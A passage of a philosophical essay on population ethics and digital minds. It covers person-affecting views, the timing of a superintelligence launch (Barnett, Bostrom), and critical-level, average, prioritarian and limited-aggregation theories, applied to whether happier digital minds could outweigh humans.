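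A person-affecting theorist could resist by appealing to something other than welfare. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these theories often treat giving away our own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as impermissible. That would help a human who owns the electricity more than one who lives on public support.

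On person-affecting views, if ten digital minds already exist, they have moral claims, but their next thousand copies have none until somebody makes them. These claims give existing digital minds some protection against being replaced. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. On the total view, this is an improvement if the newer mind has enough additional welfare. On a strong person-affecting view, the erased mind loses what might have been a very long life, and the newer mind's happiness doesn't make up for it.

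### Sharing an income and a vote

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the conflict with a universal basic income, which a government might fund through taxes and pay to people who lose their jobs to AI. Suppose the budget is 100 units a year and supports 100 humans, who need one unit each. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human uses in a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If other costs are in proportion, a digital mind needs only 1/120 of a unit a year.

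| Residents | Equal stipend | What it buys a human | What it buys a digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 1 unit | 1 year | – |
| 100 humans, 900 digital minds | 1/10 unit | 5 weeks | 12 years |
| 100 humans, 11,900 digital minds | 1/120 unit | 3 days | 1 year |

Paying unequal stipends doesn't help if officials spend the money where it buys the most life, because the money for one human year could buy 120 digital ones. Humans couldn't easily rely on wages either. If people keep making digital minds for as long as the minds earn their upkeep, competition could push wages down to the cost of running a digital mind.

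Voting raises the same difficulty, because 101 copies of one digital mind can outvote 100 humans. Democratic principles would then entitle the copies to political control, including over the stipend and property law.

To avoid these results, we would have to favour humans over minds with at least equal moral status, or limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom defend limits by imagining that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. We would then probably require parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep, or ration permits. If humans could duplicate themselves, we might make them share their vote with their duplicates.

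Limits on copying are easy to justify on a person-affecting view, although existing digital minds that want to copy themselves may lose something. The limits have to be set before the copies are made, because a government that lets copies run and then cuts off their stipends harms them.

Another option is to build minds that willingly uphold human privileges. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences so precisely to secure its consent. A strict person-affecting theorist will find it hard to object on the mind's behalf, because a mind with very different preferences would arguably have been a different individual. So if this one has a life worth living, its designers haven't made it worse off. This defense seems too easy, and it is another case of the non-identity problem.

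### A reason not to create them?

If creating happy minds would oblige us to hand over our resources, we may have a reason not to create them. Shulman and Bostrom attribute a similar argument to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued in 2010 that we have at least a human-relative moral reason to oppose creating "posthumans" with some combination of greater moral status, power and potential for well-being. A human-relative reason is a reason for humans, which the posthumans need not share.

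On person-affecting views, creating the ten minds benefits nobody, because they don't exist yet, and the human will lose 1 unit of welfare when they take the electricity. We therefore shouldn't create them, but if they already exist, we should give them the electricity. These judgments are consistent because different individuals exist at the time of each choice. It would be unwise to create the minds and rely on a promise to protect the human's share, because once they exist, the balance of welfare favours breaking the promise.

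In Agar's argument, the loss of electricity makes humans worse off, and their future duty to the digital minds matters only because it leads to that loss. Calling the duty itself a harm may seem odd, since parents who feed a child are not the child's victims. If humans ignored the duty and kept everything, creating the minds would not make them worse off, although they would be wronging the minds. The argument therefore works best for people who expect to do what they ought to do, or who expect somebody to make them.

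The comparison with parents also supports this argument. A couple may decide against a third child because their first two would have less, without thinking that the third would do anything wrong by using the family's resources. A company that creates digital minds may also leave everyone else to support them, as parents would if they made their neighbours pay for their children. But the argument applies only if existing humans lose overall. If the digital minds produce more for humans than they take, a person-affecting theorist has no such reason to oppose creating them.

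The argument is much weaker when the humans who would lose are not yet born, because of the non-identity problem. If we set out now to build digital minds in 2150, the losses of the humans alive by then don't count on a strict view. If the decision is still open in 2149, their losses do count, because the people who could lose by it already exist. On a wide view, which pairs up the members of different possible populations, their losses count even if we decide now, but we also have a reason to prefer happier successors.

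Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, opposes creating super-beneficiaries for a different reason. She accepts that we may have a duty to create them on some utilitarian views, but argues that a stronger duty overrides it. She models her argument on a moderate form of anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. Moderate anti-natalists value human life and think we should have fewer children until the population is sustainable, because climate change threatens our survival.

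She argues that super-beneficiaries would similarly endanger themselves. Their hardware would require rare earth metals, and a duty to create ever more of them would lead us to mine those metals until none were left. A smaller human population could live on renewable resources, but even a digital population of stable size would eventually run out of metals. Manufacturing, energy use and toxic waste would also threaten humans.

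This is a good argument against unlimited copying, but a weak one against creating any super-beneficiaries at all. Super-beneficiaries get unusually high welfare from their resources, so it is odd to call them wasteful, and recycling or new materials could postpone the shortage. Even if the metals ran out after a thousand years of happy digital lives, it is hard to see why those lives should never have begun. The moderate anti-natalist concludes only that there should be fewer humans for now. Conklin's point about pollution is more useful to a person-affecting theorist, since it concerns harm to people who exist anyway.

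### Replacing people by force

Killing people to make room for happier minds harms them, and so does depriving them of income or land. On strong person-affecting views, the future welfare of minds that don't exist yet doesn't offset this harm. These views therefore condemn forced replacement, but not necessarily the gentle extinction that Shiller describes, in which people choose to have fewer children.

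Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides views about human extinction into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. People with strict person-affecting views usually accept this. They can say that a massacre is terrible for its victims, but not that it is worse because later generations never exist.

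Even the case against force weakens once digital minds exist and need the resources. In the electricity example, killing the human would save ten minds with a hundred times as much to lose. Someone who still thinks the killing is wrong must appeal to the human's rights or refuse to add up the digital minds' claims.

### Barnett on the cost of delay

People alive now may also gain from advanced AI, especially if it improves medicine. Matthew Barnett uses this possibility to challenge the case for delaying AI for safety. That case holds that extinction would forfeit so much future value that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a long delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces it to Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*.

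Barnett replies that an asteroid could end civilization, whereas AIs that wiped us out might carry it on. An impartial utilitarian can't simply assume that an AI civilization would contain less value than ours. Without that assumption, the clearest trade-off is between the risk that AI kills people alive now and the benefits those people lose if AI is delayed.

He illustrates the trade-off with a ten-year pause that halves the risk of catrastrophe from 2% to 1%. If 68 million people die in each of those years, and AI-enabled medicine would have saved them, the pause leads to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population. The lower risk of catastrophe saves an expected 1% of the population, or roughly 80 million people. A two-year pause with the same effect on risk would also lead to more deaths than it prevented.

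On these figures, the benefits of a pause equal its harms if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts. One critic replied that he expects a reduction of notably more than one point a year. Barnett's calculation also assumes that AI will eventually prevent nearly all deaths, and will do so sooner than other medical research would. It gives no weight to anyone's wish that humanity should continue. But it does show that if only people now alive count, delay isn't automatically the cautious choice.

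### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) develops this kind of reasoning in more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when launching superintelligence would most benefit people now alive, and compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine reduces everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives them 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now rather than never raises life expectancy if

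(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the probability of failure. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the original 40, the threshold falls to 33%.

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption rather than a forecast. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (November 2026) gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years.

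The next model allows us to wait. Safety research lowers the risk a little each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. It is best to launch at once if the current risk is below

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after it and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom uses 1/40 for *m*₀ and 1/1,400 for *m*₁. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. With that rate of safety progress, he finds the following best waiting times.

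| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

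In a further model, safety research is assumed to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study that system. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and healthy. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

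Assuming a constant death rate of 1/40 a year makes waiting look worse than it is. That rate implies that 22% of people now alive would die within ten years, while Barnett's figures imply about 8%, because most people die late in life. If we put the current death rate of about 0.8% a year into Bostrom's formula, the risk below which we should launch at once falls from 19% to about 7%. At an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is then several years instead of eight months.

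### What the timing model leaves out

The model also assumes that everyone shares in the longer lives. A commenter asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires did. Average life expectancy across eight billion people would then rise by less than five hours. Bostrom accepts that a much longer wait could be justified if medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence. He models a large fall in the death rate but doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is, and other commenters complained about this.

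A more basic objection is that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit pointed out in the same discussion that they may want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents does the opposite, and that AI might help people understand the world. He left the wish for the world not to end for a separate analysis.

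In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out his own preference that future generations exist and do well. If fulfilling people's preferences is part of what makes their lives go well, a person-affecting theorist can count an existing person's wish for humanity to survive without counting the welfare of anyone who doesn't exist yet.

Even a modest concern for future generations greatly lengthens the best delay before launch. One reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would drop from nearly 19% to about 6%.

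Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that we can analyse a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but a few developers might make this choice for everyone, whereas patients normally decide for themselves whether to have surgery.

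Another commenter noted that the go/no-go model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a policy of killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance. A person-affecting theorist can agree, but has to base the difference on something other than expected years of life.

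Bostrom also sets aside the possibility of digital minds with moral status. If superintelligence brings them into existence, they will compete for the resources that long human lives require. At the exchange rate in the basic income example, the resources needed for 1,360 extra years of one human life could support 163,200 years of digital life. A person-affecting theorist might therefore support a fast launch for the sake of living humans and then have to give those resources to the minds it created. The conflict would be milder if the economy grew enough to support everyone, or if developers could build superintelligence without making it conscious.

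### Enhancing people who already exist

Existing people might become super-beneficiaries themselves. If a human could change in ways that raised their welfare from 1 to 100, the full gain of 99 would count on a person-affecting view. On a strong person-affecting view, creating a new mind with a welfare of 100 would not count as a benefit at all.

Shulman and Bostrom compare using additional hardware to run an existing mind faster with using it to run a second mind. On the total view, the second mind might be just as good. A person-affecting view favors speeding up the existing mind, because this benefits someone who already exists instead of adding someone new. A human who had moved to a computer could benefit in this way, but so could the digital minds already there. Banning copying therefore wouldn't limit their claims, because each of them could keep using more hardware to run faster.

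Biological humans are harder to improve. Shulman and Bostrom expect that making our lives much happier would require brain surgery, elaborate drugs or something equivalent, and that radical changes might destroy personal identity. In that case, a happier person would have replaced the original, who would not have benefited. But if the changes were gradual enough for each person to survive them, everyone now alive could eventually give up human biology without anyone being worse off.

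## Do critical levels, averages or priority for the worse off block replacement?

Person-affecting views give little or no weight to minds that would otherwise never exist. Other theories count everyone's welfare but, unlike the total view, don't judge how good a world is by the plain sum. They subtract something for each life, take an average, or give extra weight to people who are badly off. Philosophers developed these theories mostly to avoid an unwelcome implication of the total view for human populations, so it is an open question whether they also count against replacing humanity with happier digital minds.

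### The Repugnant Conclusion

That implication is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that for any population with very high welfare, however large, some larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living (Arrhenius, *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*). Parfit suggested that such lives might contain nothing good except muzak and potatoes. The total view implies the conclusion because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any large amount.

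Digital minds could make this a practical problem. A thousand minds with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 100,000, and slightly more than a million minds with a welfare of 0.1 each would exceed that. If drab minds took few enough resources to run, someone who had replaced humanity with blissful minds to increase total welfare would then have to replace those minds with drab ones.

In 1984 two economists proposed a way out, in Blackorby and Donaldson's *Social criteria for evaluating population change*. On critical-level utilitarianism, the value of a world in which *n* individuals ever live is

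(*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*),

where each *w* is one individual's lifetime welfare and *c* is the critical level. Adding a life at exactly *c* makes the world neither better nor worse. If *c* is zero, this is the total view. If *c* is above zero, a life between zero and *c* is worth living for the one who lives it, but adding it makes the world worse. With *c* at 0.5, a million minds at 0.1 have a value of −400,000, while the thousand blissful minds have a value of 99,500.

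Critical-level views imply that adding a life worth living can make the world worse, which may seem strange. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, reply that people who never exist have no interests, so nobody loses when we decline to create them. This explains why we needn't create such people, but not why creating them would be bad. Their main argument is a proof about rankings of populations. It assumes that a ranking should treat everyone alike, place a population higher whenever someone gains and nobody loses, make no sudden jumps, and ignore people who exist with the same welfare in both of the worlds being compared. It also assumes that in at least one case, adding a life leaves the world equally good. The only rankings that meet these conditions and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion are critical-level ones with *c* above zero, though they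 may also give extra weight to the badly off.

The critical level applies only to adding lives. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with a critical level of 2 and two existing people, whose lifetime welfare is 4 and 1. Subtracting the critical level from each person's welfare gives this world a value of 2 − 1 = 1. If ending the second person's life early would lower their lifetime welfare to zero, the value would fall to 2 − 2 = 0. It would have been better not to create that person, but now that they exist, we have the usual reason to let them live. The same would be true of a digital mind whose creation was a mistake.

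### Happier minds gain from a critical level

In the running example, the human adds 1 − *c* to the value of the world and the ten digital minds add 10 × (100 − *c*).

| Critical level | One human at 1 | Ten digital minds at 100 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total view) | 1 | 1,000 | Digital minds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 995 | Digital minds |
| 1 | 0 | 990 | Digital minds |
| 50 | −49 | 500 | Digital minds |
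| 105 | −104 | −50 | Digital minds |
| 112 | −111 | −120 | Human |

Raising the critical level from zero to 0.5 increases the digital minds' advantage from 1,000:1 to 1,990:1. The 0.5 subtracted from every life is half of the human's welfare but only half a percent of a digital mind's. A critical level therefore strengthens the argument from intensity.

Adding the human is the better option only if *c* exceeds 111. All eleven lives then count as negative, and one bad addition is less bad than ten. An empty world, with a value of zero, would be better than either, so people who want humanity to survive should not welcome this result.

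A critical level does help against the argument from numbers when the digital minds are worse off than we are. If each of the ten minds has a welfare of 0.4, they outweigh the human by 4 to 1 on the total view, but with *c* at 0.5 they score −1 against the human's 0.5. This protection ends just above the critical level, since a mind at 0.51 adds 0.01 and 51 such minds would outweigh the human. And if digital minds are as happy as we are, ten of them outweigh one human by 5 to 0.5, the same 10 to 1 ratio as on the total view.

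The critical level also affects which digital minds we should build. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, consider a fixed resource that we must share equally among however many individuals we create. The higher the critical level, the smaller the best population. Suppose, for illustration, that we have 1,000 units of hardware and that a mind's welfare is the square root of the number of units it runs on. On the total view, a hundred thousand minds with a welfare of 0.1 are ten times better than a thousand minds with a welfare of 1, and dividing the hardware further is always better. With a critical level of 0.5, the best number is a thousand minds, and with a critical level of 5, it is ten minds with a welfare of 10 each. So a critical level can count against creating vast numbers of tiny minds, but it favours fewer, happier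 digital minds instead, not humans.

### The Sadistic Conclusion and critical ranges

Arrhenius raised the best-known objection to positive critical levels, which is that they imply the Sadistic Conclusion that adding people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding people whose lives are. If *c* is 0.5, adding a thousand digital minds with welfare of 0.4 lowers the value of the world by 100, while adding one human in agony, with welfare of −99, lowers it by 99.5. On this view, we should therefore prefer to create the human in agony, even though all of the digital minds would be glad to be alive.

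A defender could reply that enough small losses can together outweigh one large loss. But this kind of reasoning led to the Repugnant Conclusion, which critical levels were supposed to avoid. *Population Ethics* points out that the problem also gets worse as the critical level rises.

Critical-range views replace the single critical level with a range. Adding a life above the range makes the world better, adding one below it makes the world worse, and adding one within it makes the resulting world incomparable with the original. If the range starts at zero and ends where lives become clearly worthwhile, the view avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga examine several versions and show that the range can't have gaps under some plausible conditions. On one version, a world is better than another only if it has more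 value at every critical level in the range.

Suppose the range of critical levels runs from 0 to 0.9. The ten blissful minds have a higher total than the human at every level in it, by 1,000 to 1 at the bottom and 991 to 0.1 at the top, so replacing the human is better. The two outcomes would be incomparable only if the range extended beyond 111, and it would then include even the digital minds' lives.

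With ten digital minds at 0.4, the digital outcome is better at critical levels below one third and the human outcome is better at levels above it, so neither is better under a critical range. The human outcome was better under a single critical level of 0.5, so the range protects us less here.

Adding lives within the range can also keep a serious loss from making the world worse. Suppose a company creates a thousand minds with a welfare of 0.4 each, and in doing so lowers the welfare of a hundred existing humans from 1 to 0. The humans lose 100 in total. The new minds contribute anything from 400 to −500, depending on the critical level, so the overall change is between 300 and −600. On this view the world hasn't become worse, although a hundred people have lost everything that made their lives good and the only compensation is lives that weren't worth adding for their own sake.

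### Could digital minds have a higher critical level?

So far the critical level has been the same for everyone, but the result could change if digital minds had a much higher one than humans. Economists have applied theories of this kind to other species. Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) used criteria that count both the welfare and the number of animals to assess farming and animal research, because these create animals that would not otherwise exist. They concluded that, where using animals is acceptable at all, an unregulated market produces too many food animals.

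Later writers asked whether each species should have its own critical level. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, report that Blackorby and his co-authors think humans should have a higher level than mice or fish, because humans can care about their own past and future. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that critical levels cause problems whether they are universal or vary by species. In Cato and Ishida's account of his argument, humans might have a higher level because we naturally live longer.

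Both reasons suggest an even higher level for digital minds that think better and live longer than we do. But that level would have to be extremely high to change the result. If the human level is 0.5 and the digital level is a hundred times higher, at 50, the ten minds add 500 and the human adds 0.5, which is the original ratio of 1,000 to 1. Adding the human is better only if the digital level exceeds 99.95. We would then be subtracting half of a human's welfare and nearly all of a digital mind's, and it is hard to think of a reason to do this other than to get the answer we wanted.

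Cato and Ishida think that even a modest difference of this kind is implausible. They imagine the Eloi, humans with much less cognitive capacity than ours. If beings with greater capacity have a higher critical level, some moderately good lives improve the world when an Eloi lives them but make it worse when one of us does. Compared with digital minds, we would be in the Eloi's position. If the critical level for digital minds is 50, a digital mind with a welfare of 40 makes the world worse, while a human with a welfare of 1 makes it better. If this seems easier to accept because 40 is a poor life for a mind of that kind, we should question the figure of 40 rather than adjust the critical level.

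A higher critical level for digital minds also leads to a new version of the Sadistic Conclusion. If the level is 0.5 for humans and 100 for digital minds, creating a miserable human with welfare of −1 lowers the value of the world by 1.5, while creating a digital mind with welfare of 98 lowers it by 2. It would then be better to create the miserable human than a digital mind whose life is 98 times as good as a happy human's.

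Cato and Ishida show that if the critical levels for humans and animals differ and neither is below zero, we must accept one of two conclusions. Either enough barely happy animals are better than any human population, or a single miserable human is better than any large enough number of animals at some positive level of welfare. They are inclined to accept the second.

Cato and Ishida also describe a theory that avoids both. It ranks worlds by the human population alone and considers other species only to break ties. This would block replacement however many or however happy the digital minds were. They admit that the theory looks speciesist. They think it may be defensible when the other species is an insect, but more doubtful when it is a whale. It is more doubtful still for minds with a hundred times our welfare. If greater capacities justify our priority over insects, they would seem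 to justify the digital minds' priority over us.

### Averages and variable value

On the average view, one world is better than another if and only if its average welfare is higher. In a world of a hundred humans, each with a welfare of 1, replacing one human with ten digital minds at 100 each raises the average to about 10, and replacing all the humans raises it to 100. If the digital minds were at 1 each, the average wouldn't change, and if they were at 0.4, it would fall. So in this example the average view blocks the argument from numbers but not the argument from intensity.

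The average view is also worse for humans than the total view in one respect. After ninety-nine exchanges, one human lives alongside 990 digital minds and the average is 99.9. The average would be 100 if that human had never existed, so on this view the human's existence makes the world worse, even if nobody else could use the resources. The average view also implies that creating one miserable mind can be better than creating ten modestly happy humans. If we start with a thousand digital minds at 100, adding one mind at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding the ten humans lowers it to 99.0.

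Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to defend the average view against some objections. One is that killing people of below-average happiness might seem to improve the world. He answers that we should average over lifetime welfare, which an early death usually lowers. Another is that whether we should have a child seems to depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because they are part of the average too. This second problem affects replacement because, if past humans count, the number of digital minds matters. A larger digital population gives past humans less weight in the average. If a hundred humans with welfare of 1 have already lived, a hundred digital successors at 100 raise the average over all time to 50.5, while a thousand raise it to 91.

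Grill proposes that we average the welfare of the lives that begin in each period and then add up the averages. If a generation of humans with average welfare of 1 is followed by another like it, the total is 2. If digital minds with average welfare of 100 follow instead, the total is 101, however many there are. If nobody follows, the total is 1. Unlike strong person-affecting views, this view gives us a reason to want successors, but it gives us a much stronger reason to want digital ones. Human successors would produce a higher total only if they lasted more than a hundred times as long as digital ones.

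Variable value views, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed in the 1980s, are a compromise between the total and average views. The simplest multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly towards a limit. Suppose a population of *N* counts as 100*N*/(*N* + 100). A hundred people then count as 50, a thousand as about 91, and no population as more than 100. The world of a hundred humans has a value of 50 and the world of a thousand blissful digital minds has a value of about 9,091, so the digital world is about 182 times as valuable.

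The argument from numbers is much weaker with this function. However many copies we run, digital minds at 1 are never quite twice as good as the hundred humans, and digital minds at 0.4 are always worse than the humans, because their value stays below 40.

At large population sizes, variable value views behave like the average view, so they may approve of adding miserable lives. Limiting the total value of happy lives while counting every miserable life in full prevents this, but Parfit found the result absurd because a good population can become bad just by growing. Suppose that 99% of digital minds have a welfare of 100 and 1% have −100. On one such view, a thousand of these minds have a total value of about 8,083, while twenty thousand have a total value of about −10,050. This would be a reason to keep a digital civilization small, but a human population with the same proportion of unhappy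 people would also become bad as it grew.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They convert each person's welfare into moral value with a function that rises more slowly at higher levels, and add up the results. With the square root as the function, if a human and a digital mind already exist with welfare of 1 and 100, one more unit for the human matters more than eight more for the digital mind.

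This gives existing humans some protection, but it doesn't prevent replacement. The human contributes √1 = 1 and each digital mind contributes √100 = 10, so the ten digital minds outweigh the human by 100 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. Even if we ignored all welfare above the human level, so that each digital mind counted the same as the human, the ten would still outweigh the human by 10 to 1.

No other function for weighting individual welfare would block replacement either. As long as the human's life has positive value and a happier life never has less value than a less happy one, ten happier minds must be worth at least ten times as much as one human. Giving priority to badly off individuals therefore doesn't refute Beneficent Replacement, the principle that exchanging a happy human for ten much happier digital minds always improves the world. This argument doesn't cover giving priority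 to badly off groups.

Priority also strengthens the argument from numbers when the minds are drab. Ten minds at 0.4 have a prioritarian value of about 6.3, compared with the human's 1, while on the total view the ratio is only 4 to 1. Priority raises the ratio because it gives the most weight to the first units of welfare in any life, and every new life adds more of those units. Critical levels have the opposite effect, helping to block replacement by drab minds but not by blissful ones. Following Blackorby and colleagues, we can combine the two by subtracting the square root of the critical level *c* from the square root of each life's welfare. With *c* at 0.5, the human's life has more value than the ten drab minds, but the blissful minds have 317 times the value of the human's life.

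A theorist could block both arguments by ignoring welfare above the human level and then taking an average. The digital minds and the human would each score 1, so the exchange would make the world neither better nor worse. But the theory would also imply, implausibly, that lowering the digital minds' welfare from 100 to 1 or raising a human's from 1 to 100 makes no difference to the value of the world. It would also have the problems of the average view, and it would give us no reason to prefer human successors.

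### What the impossibility results imply

Each of these theories has at least one consequence that seems absurd. Arrhenius (2000) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that any theory that ranks populations by welfare alone and meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) gives a version with weaker assumptions. The proof compares four populations, where welfare levels 1, 2 and 3 are the lowest at which life is worth living.

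| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | A vast number of lives at levels 1 and 2 |
| Q | Many excellent lives and some terrible ones |
| R | Fewer excellent lives, and the rest at level 3 |
| S | As many lives as in P, all at level 3 |

If we choose the numbers suitably, five plausible conditions lead to a contradiction.

1. P is at least as good as Q. Adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding some number of terrible ones. And a slight loss to one of the best off can be made up for by gains at least as large to enough of the worst off.
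2. Q is at least as good as R. If enough people have excellent lives instead of drab ones, this can outweigh raising the terrible lives to level 3.
3. R is at least as good as S. This follows from the condition behind step 2 and one more: adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding some terrible lives together with any number of drab ones.
4. S is better than P, because the two are the same size, S is perfectly equal and everyone in S is better off than anyone in P.

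By the first three steps P is at least as good as S, but by the fourth it is worse.

The total view rejects step 3 because it implies that enough drab lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones. Theories with a positive critical level reject step 1 because they imply that enough drab lives can be worse than a few terrible ones. Knutsson would reject step 2 because he thinks it is immoral to let gains for happy people outweigh someone else's misery. He concludes that the theorems do not threaten views like his.

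Parfit hoped that imprecision could stop a chain of small steps from leading from excellent lives to drab ones. The chain could break if a slight fall in the quality of the best lives made two worlds only roughly comparable. Arrhenius replies that a life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living. Sixty splendid years followed by twenty horrible ones might be such a life. Quality in Parfit's sense needn't fall along the chain, so it's unclear what would make the worlds only roughly comparable.

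Doubts about measuring digital welfare don't avoid the theorem either, because the proof requires only that we can rank some lives as better than others, not that we can measure how much better they are. Denying that "at least as good as" is transitive doesn't help much. Arrhenius says that the theorem can be restated in terms of what we ought to choose, and that version leads to a situation in which every available action is wrong.

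Showing that a theory has an absurd consequence is therefore not enough to refute it, since every theory that ranks populations has one. A supporter of replacement can't dismiss critical levels merely by pointing to the Sadistic Conclusion, because the total view has the Repugnant Conclusion, and a critic can't refute the total view merely by pointing out that it favours replacing humanity. Both can still argue that some consequences are worse than others. A critic who finds replacement harder to accept than any of the five conditions is entitled to count it heavily against the total view.

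Most of the alternatives open to this critic also favor replacement. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* notes that if every theory recommended the same climate policy, the paradoxes of population ethics would make no practical difference to that choice. The running example is close to such a case. The total, average, variable value and prioritarian views all rank the ten blissful minds above the human, as does critical-level utilitarianism with any level below 111, so a critic can't avoid replacement just by moving from one of these theories to another.

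## Can we refuse to add up the claims of many digital minds?

Total, average and critical-level theories all combine everyone's welfare into a single score, and they disagree only about how to do it. Some philosophers think we shouldn't combine it at all. They would compare what one individual stands to gain or lose with what another does, and at least in some cases they refuse to weigh a crowd's total gain against one person's loss. If a human has to die so that a million digital minds can each gain a little, the human loses far more than any one of those minds gains.

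### The separateness of persons

In 1971, John Rawls gave the best-known argument for refusing to add up different individuals' claims. It makes sense for me to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because I both suffer the pain and get the benefit. Rawls objected that utilitarians reason the same way about a whole society, as if it were one large person. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) puts the point in terms of complaints. If stopping a train to save a man on the track makes thousands of passengers late, each passenger has a small complaint, but nobody experiences all the lateness, so nobody has one large complaint to set against the man's death.

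A utilitarian can reply that the people who benefit are separate individuals too, each with only one life. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts making some people worse off to benefit others. The separateness of persons therefore doesn't rule out adding up benefits across lives, but it does mean that we can't justify doing so just by pointing to the way sensible people plan their own lives.

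In 1977 John Taurek argued that if we can save either one stranger or five others from death, we should give everyone an equal chance, for instance by tossing a coin. His reason was that each of the five has as much to lose as the one, and nobody has five times as much.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is more moderate. On this theory, an action is right if and only if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes two restrictions on what counts as a reasonable objection. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them, not because it lowers total welfare. And we must compare each person's complaint separately with each complaint on the other side. In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and we can spare him an hour of severe pain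 only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. No viewer's disappointment comes close to Jones's pain, so we should help him however many people are watching.

Comparing claims in pairs doesn't commit us to Taurek's coin flip. Frances Kamm suggests that when people on both sides have equal claims, we can balance them one against one and favor the side with people left over. We would then favor five people over one without adding up their claims. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, also tries to give weight to the number of people without directly counting them.

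### Headaches and paralysis

If the strongest claim always wins, we must save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis. Many people who would never let someone die to cure headaches find this too extreme. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a compromise, now usually called limited aggregation, on which weaker claims can add up against a stronger one only if they are strong enough to be relevant to it.

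*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. They answered two questions about whether we should ever let one young adult die to help enough other people.

| View | Enough people with a mild headache? | Enough people facing paraplegia? | Share who gave both answers |
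|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all claims | Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
| The strongest claim wins | No | No | 31.2% |
| Limited aggregation | No | Yes | 63.9% |

Voorhoeve admits that the sample probably included too many people with a special interest in the topic, but the result suggests that the compromise appeals to more than just a few moral philosophers. He also mentions that the public was outraged in 1990 when officials in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and put capping teeth ahead of treating appendicitis.

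His version has five parts.

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its owner stands to gain, and the worse off she would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
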